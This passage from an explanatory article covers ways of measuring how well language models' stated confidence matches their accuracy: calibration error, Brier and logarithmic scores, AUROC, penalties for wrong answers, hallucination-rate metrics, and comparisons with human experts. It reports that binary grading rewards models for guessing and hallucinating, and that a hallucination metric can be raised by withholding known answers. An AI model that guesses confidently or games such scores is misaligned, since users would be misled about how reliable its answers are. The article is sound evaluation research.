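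Bias in the estimate can also lead researchers to choose the wrong method for correcting a model's confidence. Roelofs and colleagues used standard ECE to choose among three such methods for each of ten image classifiers. They chose the best method, as judged by a more careful estimate, for only three of the ten.

### Which way the error goes, and where

An ECE of 10 points can mean that a model is overconfident, underconfident or some of each. *ConfidenceBench* therefore also reports a signed overconfidence figure. If the two figures are the same size, as with B, all the gaps between confidence and accuracy go in the same direction. If ECE is large and the signed figure is near zero, the model is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

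The average also doesn't show where the errors are. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports the gap at each of five confidence levels. At the highest level, the gap was 0.8 points for GPT-5.2, 5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 points for Gemini 3.1. Opus's largest gap at any level, known as its maximum calibration error, was 22 points, so at least one lower level was much less reliable than its highest. The maximum is useful if you mean to rely on every level, but it often comes from the level with the fewest answers, where chance affects the result most.

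Gaps between confidence and accuracy can be expensive when confidence is high. The same paper gives the example of a model that is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 95%. Someone who trusted the 95% would risk $19 to win $1, and would lose an average of $5 per bet.

### Better estimates

The simplest improvement is to give each bin the same number of answers. Models' confidence tends to bunch near the top of the scale, so with equal-width bins most answers fall into one bin and the others are nearly empty. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins consistently gave less biased estimates. Equal-count bins work less well for stated confidence, because if a model gives 95% as its confidence on half its answers, any boundary dividing those answers is arbitrary. In that case, it makes more sense to treat each stated figure as its own bin, as in the calculation for B,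 and to merge rarely used figures.

The best number of bins grows with the number of answers. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive an optimal number from limits on the bias. Roelofs and colleagues instead choose the number from the data. Their method adds equal-count bins one at a time and stops before accuracy falls from one bin to the next. It assumes that a model's true accuracy rises with its confidence, so any measured fall is noise. This method chose the best correction for seven of the ten image classifiers. The assumption is riskier for stated confidence, since a chatbot's true accuracy could be lower on answers it gives with 100% confidence than on those it gives with 90%.

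Another approach is to subtract the error that chance would produce, which is easiest with squared gaps. If a share a of the n answers in a bin are right, chance adds about a(1 − a)/(n − 1) to the squared gap. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to 20 answers and 12 are right. The squared gap is 0.010, but chance alone would add about 0.6 × 0.4/19, or 0.013, so there is no sign of miscalibration. With 120 right out of 200, chance would add only 0.001, leaving 0.009, which is equivalent to a gap of about 9 points. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, this kind of correction did better than their own method when the model was perfectly calibrated, and somewhat worse when it had realistic errors.

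*V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a function, fitted on separate data, that predicts accuracy from confidence. To estimate ordinary ECE, the function only has to be right about whether true accuracy is above or below the stated confidence. When it gets this wrong, the estimate is off in proportion to the true gap between accuracy and confidence, so mistakes about small gaps have little effect. Because the direction of the gap is predicted from separate data, random errors tend to cancel out.

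### Smoothing and distance from calibration

The model that says 49% and 51% shows how differently the alternatives to ECE can behave.

| Measure | Result for the 49%/51% model |
|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 49 points |
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 0 points |
| Smoothed ECE | about 6 points |
| Distance from calibration | 1 point |

*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) removes the boundaries between bins. Each answer counts towards all nearby confidence levels, with a weight that fades with distance, so a slight change in a confidence figure changes the result only slightly. The user has no settings to choose. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the method searches for the one smoothing width that equals the resulting error. Błasiok and Nakkiran also provide a matching reliability diagram and free software for drawing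 it.

Błasiok and colleagues propose judging other measures against the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change to a model's confidence figures that would make them perfectly calibrated. For the 49%/51% model, that change is only one point, which moves every figure to 50%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that shifting a model's figures by one point on average changes this distance by at most one point.

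Calibration distance is hard to compute. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that calculating it exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. The number of answers needed for a good estimate also grows with at least the square root of the number of possible questions. Researchers who have only the confidence figures and the outcomes can't determine the distance, because models with identical records can be at different distances. Błasiok and colleagues show that one such distance can be roughly the square of another, as 0.01 is the square of 0.1.

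They do offer an easily computed upper limit on the true distance, which is ordinary ECE plus the bin width. With 15 bins, the 49%/51% model's ECE of zero becomes a limit of 6.7 points, above the true distance of 1. With ten bins, B's ECE of 3 points becomes a limit of 13. They also advise shifting all the bin boundaries by the same random amount, so that the result doesn't depend on where the boundaries were first placed.

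The 49%/51% model's figures are close to calibrated ones, but they are poor figures to act on. Someone who acts only at 70% confidence or more would never act, even though every 51% answer is right. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) consider decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, and compare a user who takes the figures at face value with one who knows how often answers given each figure are right. Over all such decisions, the most the first user can lose relative to the second is between the square of ECE (computed without bins) and twice ECE. For this model it is at least 0.24. ECE is therefore closer to what a user stands to lose, while distance from calibration is steadier and ignores differences as small as those from rounding.

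None of these methods detects flat confidence. A model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, still scores zero on smoothed ECE and on distance from calibration. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) criticizes smoothed diagrams for this reason, and plots calibration together with sharpness, a measure of how informative the confidence values are. In its experiments, it was hard to choose between two methods of correcting a model using the smoothed diagrams alone.

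### Calibration within subgroups

A good overall figure can also hide a large error in one group, as it did with the multilingual model's Portuguese answers about dates and times. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease model that is calibrated for patients in general but not for a small group with a certain medical history. Suppose it gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk and 200 of them develop the disease, so the ECE is zero. If 50 of the patients have that history and 20 of those develop the disease, their real risk is about 40%, twice the model's estimate.

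Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within each of a large collection of such groups, which may overlap. It also partly fixes flat confidence. If A gets 90% of its history questions right and 50% of its chemistry questions right, then it is miscalibrated in both subjects when it says 70% on everything.

The more groups researchers check, the more likely they are to find a large gap between confidence and accuracy by chance. If they divide 400 questions into 20 subjects of 20 questions each, the largest gap in any subject will typically be 20 points, even for a perfectly calibrated model with 70% accuracy. Researchers should choose the groups before seeing the results and retest any surprising gap on new questions.

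### Confidence intervals

The bootstrap is the usual way to show how much an estimate depends on the particular questions. A computer draws a new set of answers at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recomputes the error. It does this a thousand times or more, then reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

Bootstrapping works poorly for uncorrected ECE, because each resampled set adds new chance error to what was already there. The resulting interval is too high and can exclude zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. Bootstrapping a bias-corrected estimate works better, as does using a formula such as the one that *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives for squared gaps. You can also simulate the scores of a perfectly calibrated model by repeatedly marking each answer right at random with its stated probability and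 computing ECE. If the real ECE falls within the usual range of these results, the test has not detected miscalibration.

### What to report

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All of them gave results on dozens of benchmarks, and none reported calibration. They propose that every benchmark result should come with a calibration score, and that leaderboards should add a column for it. That would be an improvement, but readers can't interpret an ECE of 5 points without some further information:

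- where the confidence figure came from, such as token probabilities or a stated percentage, and the exact wording of any request for it
- which questions the model answered, how many there were, and how the researchers decided which answers were right
- the number of bins, whether they have equal widths or equal counts, and which bin a figure on the boundary belongs to (or the smoothing method, if there are no bins)
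- accuracy and average confidence, which together give the direction of the overall error
- a confidence interval, and the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same number of questions
- a reliability diagram with the number of answers in each bin
- results for any subgroups that matter to users
- a measure that flat confidence can't satisfy, such as AUROC, or the Brier score with the score for a constant answer beside it.

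## Scoring rules, ranking measures and credit for declining to answer

Answerer A, who says 70% on everything, has a calibration error of zero and so ranks ahead of B, although B's confidence is more useful. The Brier score ranks B ahead of A. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A gets 0.09 on each of its 70 right answers and 0.49 on each of its 30 wrong ones, which averages 0.21. B averages 0.1515.

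### Why honesty gives the best score

Suppose you believe that your answer has probability p of being right, and you state confidence c. Your expected Brier score is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Only the (c − p)² term depends on the confidence you state, and it is smallest when c equals p. Overstating or understating your confidence by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the average penalty. A score that is best on average when you state p is called a proper scoring rule.

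Some scores that look sensible are not proper. If researchers averaged the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, without squaring it, someone who believed an answer was 70% likely to be right would expect a score of 0.42 for saying 70% and a better score of 0.30 for saying 100%. The best strategy would be to claim certainty about anything they thought more likely than not.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, and setting the derivative of its expected value to zero again gives c = p. It differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing confident errors more heavily. A wrong answer at 99% scores 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 99.9% the penalties are 0.998 and 6.9, and at 100% they are 1 and infinity. If B had said 100% instead of 95%, its Brier score would have risen only from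 0.1515 to 0.156, but six wrong answers would have raised its logarithmic score from 0.48 to infinity.

The logarithmic score makes sense where being certain and wrong could be disastrous. But language models often state 100% confidence, and a single error at that level would put a model last, however well it did otherwise. Researchers can avoid this by capping confidence at, say, 99%, although the ranking may then depend on the cap.

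When the answerer also chooses the answer, both scores reward stating honest confidence in that answer, but not choosing the best one. Someone who picks an option they know to be wrong and states 0% confidence gets a perfect score. Evaluations therefore have to report accuracy alongside the Brier score, or use a score that also rewards being right.

### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

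In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. Put all the answers with the same confidence into a group. Let n_k be the number of answers in group k, c_k their confidence and a_k the share that are right, and let a be the accuracy over all N answers. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

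The calibration error here is like ECE, but with squared gaps. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between groups, so it is higher when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty is the score a model would get by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

B's calibration error is 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.90)², or 0.0015, because its answers at 40% confidence are right 40% of the time and add nothing. Its resolution is 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.70)² + 0.4 × (0.40 − 0.70)², or 0.06. The uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so B's score is 0.0015 − 0.06 + 0.21, or 0.1515. A has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score equals the uncertainty, 0.21. B's overconfidence raises its score much less than its discrimination lowers it.

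The split needs several answers in each group. If every answer has a different confidence figure, each group holds one answer, and the formula gives the highest possible resolution even when the figures are random. Grouping similar figures avoids this, but it again requires choosing bins and makes the formula approximate.

The uncertainty term can make Brier scores misleading when people compare models. In weather forecasting it depends on the climate, which is the same for every forecaster, but in a quiz it depends on the answerer's own accuracy and is largest at 50%. Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence each time has a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. That is better than A's 0.21, although A is equally well calibrated and gets 70% right instead of 25%.

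### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench uses that 0.1875 as its baseline. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. There were 50 questions of each of four kinds:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over
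- calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer
- word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book
- unknowable facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

The models gave an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, and were told in the prompt that 25 meant a random guess. Each model answered the whole set three times. One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. The table shows ten of the 16 results, with the Brier score that each answerer would have got by giving its overall accuracy as the probability for every question.

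| Answerer | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
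| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The last five models did worse than the random baseline, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat as a sign of poor calibration. A would fail the same test. The constant-answer column is a fairer comparison. Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did somewhat better than they would have by giving the same confidence every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about the same, Sonnet 4 did slightly worse, and Flash-Lite did far worse. Most of Flash-Lite's confidence figures were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its high-confidence answers were often wrong, which gave it an ECE of 34 points.

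The two leading models also differ in this column. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Gemini achieved it largely by answering more questions correctly. Opus's confidence improved on a constant answer by 0.079 and Gemini's by 0.040. The volunteer's improved on it by 0.103, more than any model's, but this is only one person, and the volunteer's Brier score differs from the leaders' by less than the models' scores vary from run to run.

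ConfidenceBench's "unknowable" questions may be partly answerable. The best models gave about 25% confidence on them, which is correct for a pure guess, but they were right far more often than that, presumably because some options were more plausible than others. A model that treats such questions as pure guesses looks underconfident, although its caution is reasonable.

### AUROC and its dependence on accuracy

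AUROC measures discrimination alone, by comparing the confidence of every right answer with that of every wrong one. A tie counts as half.

All of A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. B has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. In 54 × 24 = 1,296 of them, the right answer has 95% confidence and the wrong one has 40%. Another 708 are ties, which count as half each and add 354. The total is 1,650 out of 2,100, so B's AUROC is about 0.79.

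AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures. If B's figures were 20% and 10% instead of 95% and 40%, its AUROC would still be 0.79.

AUROC tends to rise with accuracy, even if the answerer is no better at judging its own answers. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, explains why. When someone decides from noisy evidence which of two options is correct, d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average evidence when one option is correct and when the other is, measured in standard deviations of the noise. A person who always picks the better-supported option gets 69% right when d′ is 1 and 84% right when d′ is 2. If two such people, one at each d′, base their confidence on the strength of the evidence without losing any information, their AUROCs are 0.66 and 0.80. Both use their evidence equally well, but the second person's evidence is better.

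Maniscalco and Lau proposed a measure called meta-d′ in 2012 to remove this effect. It is the d′ an ideal observer would need for their confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the person's does. *Rescaling confidence* (2026), which applies the measure to language models, explains that it is also independent of response bias, such as a habit of giving high ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives an efficiency, which is 1 for both people in the example. Someone who got 84% right but had an AUROC of 0.66 would have a meta-d′ of 1 and a d′ of 2, for an efficiency of one half.

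Meta-d′ depends on the assumptions of signal detection theory, which usually include two options and noise that follows a bell curve. These assumptions fit a task like judging which of two lights is brighter better than they fit a chatbot naming the author of a book. A related measure, meta-I₂ʳ, doesn't assume a bell curve. It measures how much knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right, as a share of that uncertainty.

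### Errors against the share of questions answered

A user who can leave some questions unanswered may care less about AUROC than about how many errors remain. Researchers measure this by sorting the answers by confidence, keeping the most confident ones, and plotting the error rate against coverage, the share of answers kept. A's error rate is 30% at any coverage. B's error rate is 10% up to a coverage of 60%, about 22% at 80%, and 30% when it answers everything.

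The area under this curve summarizes it in one number, which is 0.30 for A and about 0.15 for B. No answerer with 70% accuracy can get below 0.05, because even if it ranks its 30 wrong answers last, they count once coverage passes 70%. The curve depends heavily on accuracy, so a model that is right 95% of the time will beat B even if it has no discrimination. Comparing the accuracy of the answers kept with the accuracy of all answers better shows what the confidence adds. At 50% coverage, B's accuracy rises by 20 points and A's doesn't change.

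*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measured this gain for language models. Models with a higher meta-I₂ʳ gained more accuracy from answering only the half of the questions they were most confident about, with a rank correlation of 0.80. However, their accuracy on that half depended mainly on their accuracy across all the questions. To minimize errors, it may therefore be better to choose a more accurate model, even if its confidence is a worse guide to which of its answers are right.

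### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Benchmarks more often record whether a model answers or declines than how confident it is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring these choices encourages hallucinations, plausible false statements that a model presents as fact.

Kalai and colleagues begin with pre-training. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous, and a model can't work out a birthday that its training text doesn't contain. A base model trained to imitate text that states birthdays will still produce dates, most of them wrong. In a simplified setting, they prove that the model's error rate on such facts is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% wrong.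 The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, in the limited sense that it produces certain kinds of text about as often as they occur in its training data. This is different from whether a chatbot's stated confidence is calibrated. A chatbot can avoid the error by saying that it doesn't know, or it can guess a date and correctly put its confidence at 1 in 365.

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but most benchmarks penalize declining. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its instructions suggested that declining could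 score lower than an answer rated fair despite containing hallucinations.

They propose a penalty for errors, stated in the question. The model learns that it should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, for t = 0.75 it is 3, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some human exams work this way, including India's JEE entrance exam for engineering and earlier versions of the American SAT.

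This is what A and B would score on their 100 questions if they answered whenever their confidence exceeded the threshold:

| Threshold | Penalty per error | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 48 |
| 75% | 3 | 0 | 36 |
| 90% | 9 | 0 | 0 |

At a 75% threshold, A declines every question. B answers the 60 questions on which it is 95% confident and scores 54 − 6 × 3 = 36 points. At a 94% threshold, B would still answer those 60 but score about −40, because its 90% accuracy on them is below the threshold. Testing a model at several thresholds can therefore reveal overconfidence without asking the model to state its confidence. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioral calibration" for the ability to adjust which questions to answer as the threshold changes.

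Scoring of this kind is closely related to the Brier score. Declining can earn t points instead of zero, with 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, which leaves the best strategy unchanged. Now average over every threshold from 0 to 1. An answerer with confidence c answers at thresholds below c and declines at the rest, so with z as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average score is

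$$cz + \int_c^1 t\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,1 + z - (c-z)^2\,\right].$$

The last term is the Brier score for that answer. The z before it rewards a correct answer, so a model can't get the best score by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Apart from the constants, RLCR uses this reward in training.

### Testing the proposal

A revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), includes an experiment. Four models answered the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, with and without a simple check against hallucination. In the check, the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. Each cell below gives the score without the check, then with it.

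| Model | Accuracy | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check reduced every model's accuracy, so a company that wanted to top an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. When errors were penalized, the check improved every model's score, whether or not the question stated the penalty. The case for stating the penalty is that doing so raised all four models' scores even without the check, since a model can then take the penalty into account when deciding whether to guess. Claude Opus 4.5 had been losing points for its caution under ordinary marking, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the instructions stated that there was no penalty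 and told models to make their best guess.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. This is strong evidence of overconfidence on SimpleQA, though not necessarily on other questions.

### Objections to confidence thresholds

Wei Xing, in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, argues that applying such thresholds would make a chatbot worse to use. People who ask a question generally want an answer. At a threshold of 75%, for instance, B would decline 40% of its questions. This is a good argument against setting a high threshold for everyone, but the proposal is for benchmarks to use a range of thresholds, including zero. A company could train a model to follow different thresholds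 and set a low one for casual conversation.

The harder problem is that users don't say how confident a model should be before it answers. The *Nature* paper concedes that ordinary marking, with no stated penalty for errors, is closer to how people use chatbots. A model could learn to obey "answer only if you are 75% sure" on tests and still guess when given no such instruction. A good assistant has to infer from the situation how much harm an error could do. In the paper's examples, inventing the meaning of an acronym does little harm, but overstating how many people a lift can carry could kill someone.

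Dividing responses into right, wrong and declined also leaves out the partial and hedged answers that a careful person would often give. "Some time in autumn" is a useful answer to a question about a birthday, and "I'd guess 1912, but check" is better than either an unqualified 1912 or silence. Thresholds also record less than stated confidence does, since at t = 0.75 an answer given at 76% confidence looks the same as one given at 99%.

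It is also unclear how easily models can learn the behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that models Wu and colleagues had earlier trained with thresholds in the prompt did not learn to behave differently at different thresholds. It proposes a new training method, RLEC, to solve this. If training works, a good score will show that a model can follow the rule on questions like those it trained on, but that ability may not carry over to other questions.

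### AA-Omniscience

The best-known benchmark that penalizes wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). An AI system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers used leading models' results to make sure the set was hard. Models answer without web search. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than being wrong.

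The main score, originally called the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. It runs from −100 to 100. Partly correct answers and refusals count as zero. A wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1, and answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. When the benchmark launched, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

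Scores have since risen a lot. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, lowered most models' scores by dropping questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, defined as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{declined}}.$$

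This is the number of questions a model answered wrongly as a share of all those it did not answer correctly. On the new version, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. Before the update, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is much higher, at roughly 57%. Its net score and accuracy imply that it answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly, out of the 21% it didn't get right. Yet about 87% of its answers were right, leaving aside any that were partly correct. A hypothetical small model that knows 5% of the answers and has a hallucination rate of 8% would answer 7.6% of all questions incorrectly (8% of the other 95%), so more of its answers would be wrong than right.

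A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't mean you can trust a model's answers, and it doesn't measure calibration. A is perfectly calibrated at 70%. If it answers everything, all 30 of its failures are wrong answers and its rate is 100%. If its threshold for answering is above 70%, it declines everything and its rate is 0%. Its knowledge and confidence are the same in both cases. B is slightly overconfident, but if it answers only the questions it rates at 95%, it has 6 errors and 40 refusals, for a rate of 13%.

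A model's hallucination rate can get worse when it answers correctly, because right answers are left out of the denominator. If Fable 5.2 had declined one in every hundred questions, all of them ones it got right, its hallucination rate would have fallen from 12/21 to 12/22, or by about 2.6 points. Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Declining those questions would lower Fable 5.2's overall score by 0.10 points for accuracy and raise it by about 0.13 for hallucination, so the score would rise slightly because the model withheld answers it knew. The net score doesn't have this flaw, because a right answer always adds to it.

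## Choosing the people a model is compared with

Researchers can rank models by their net scores or Brier scores. To find out whether a model judges its own knowledge as well as people do, they need the same scores for people. People differ so much that the result can depend on which group they choose.

### How well calibrated people are

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from trivia questions. In the typical results that Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) summarize, people are right about 60% of the time when they say they are 70% sure, and about 75% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. When they say they are certain, they are wrong about 20% of the time. People were willing to bet money on those answers, so they weren't just stating their confidence carelessly.

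Those figures come from people with no special training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, gave the same 500 two-option questions to three groups. Participants said which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther from a third, or which of two events happened first, and then gave a probability from 50% to 100% that their answer was right. The untrained group had answered a job listing. The trained group had practised with feedback months earlier. The third group were psychologists and assistants who worked on probability judgment, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff.

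| Group | People | Right | Overconfidence | Answers marked 100% | Share of those right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12 | 68% | +6 points | 22% | 85% |
| Trained | 15 | 67% | −3 points | 10% | 96% |
| Researchers | 8 | 75% | −7 points | 8% | 97% |

Eleven of the 12 untrained people were overconfident, and all eight researchers were underconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff think the researchers knew about overconfidence and overcorrected for it. The researchers' average squared gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.0100, hardly better than the untrained group's 0.0118, while the trained group's was 0.0055.

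Whether a model reaches "human level" depends on which people it is compared with, even on the same questions. A model that is wrong on 10% of the answers it marks as certain would do better than the untrained group, which was wrong on 15% of such answers, but worse than the researchers, who were wrong on 3%.

The groups might also have ranked differently on another test, because overconfidence grows on hard questions and turns into underconfidence on easy ones (the hard-easy effect). Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimate that the untrained group's confidence would match its accuracy on a test where it got about 78% right. They put the figure at 63% for the trained group and 58% for the researchers. On an easier test, the untrained group might have been the best calibrated.

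People's calibration improved when Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave them up to 11 sessions of 200 questions and told them after each session how well calibrated they were. Training with three sessions produced the same pattern. The skill carried over only modestly to several related tasks, and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants used probabilities well on some tasks before any training.

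People can become less overconfident without learning anything about the subject. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1962 experiment by Oskamp, in which undergraduates used personality-test results to judge whether hospital patients had been admitted for psychiatric or medical reasons. Feedback on calibration lowered one group's average confidence from 78% to 74%, while its accuracy stayed at 68%. Another group learned simple rules for making the judgment, and its accuracy rose from 67% to 73% while its confidence stayed at 78%.

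Weather forecasters have the best record of any profession in this literature. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American forecasts of rain and of high and low temperatures that forecasters can give reliable probabilities. Forecasters answer the same kinds of question every day and soon find out what happened. Murphy credited the US Weather Bureau's good results, an average miss of 3 points, partly to years of experience with probabilities and partly to the forecasts being made on the job. In an earlier experiment, two forecasters consistently overestimated the probability that the next day's high would fall within a certain range.

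Physicians have done worse. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009) reports that physicians at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability of pneumonia, although they responded sensibly to how informative each symptom was. For *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), 553 practitioners estimated the probability of disease in four common scenarios. According to AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*, attending physicians, who have finished their training, put the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 50%, when the correct figure was 3% to 9%, and the chance of pneumonia after a positive X-ray at 95%, when it was 46% to 65%. The survey shows a bias towards overestimating disease, but it compared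 only a few estimates with published rates, so its results can't be used to draw a reliability diagram.

Feedback has helped physicians judge their own accuracy only on easier cases. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, interns diagnosed 65% of easy cases and 40% of difficult ones correctly, but their average confidence rating was only slightly lower on difficult cases (5.4, compared with 6.3 on easy ones). On easy cases, confidence explained 6% of the variation in accuracy among interns who got no feedback, and 22% among those who got the more effective of two kinds. On difficult cases it explained 1% or 2%, with or without feedback. The study calls this calibration, but such a correlation is closer to discrimination. *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* also found no improvement on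 harder cases when residents saw the correct diagnosis. The feedback made them more underconfident about the cases they had got right.

### What each group can tell you

| People | Question the comparison can answer |
|---|---|
| Representative sample of adults | Where would the model rank in the population? |
| Well-educated adults | Does the model judge its knowledge as well as an educated person? |
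| Paid online participants | Does the model differ from people who take online studies? |
| Experts in the subject | Is the model's confidence as reliable as a specialist's? |
| The model's users | Would users do better to rely on their own judgment? |

A representative sample suits questions that most adults can attempt. It suits specialist questions poorly because most people will guess. Someone who guesses on a four-option medical exam and reports 25% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated. A model could therefore be worse calibrated than people who know no medicine, which is another reason to also report accuracy and discrimination.

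Comparing a model with more educated people may not raise the calibration standard much. Lichtenstein and colleagues compared psychology graduate students with their usual volunteers, mostly undergraduates, on sets of questions matched for difficulty. The graduate students were only slightly better calibrated.

Ordinary people, such as those Cash and colleagues compared with chatbots, are easiest to recruit through websites that pay people to take part in studies. But the people who sign up aren't a random sample of adults, and a fixed fee per task gives them a reason to hurry.

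Experts set a higher standard of accuracy, but not necessarily of calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both sets and were no better calibrated on their own subject. The weather forecasters' record suggests that good calibration depends on practice at stating probabilities and finding out the results. Superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, have had this practice, so they are a demanding group to compare a model with. Competitive quiz players get similar practice from deciding when they know enough to risk an answer.

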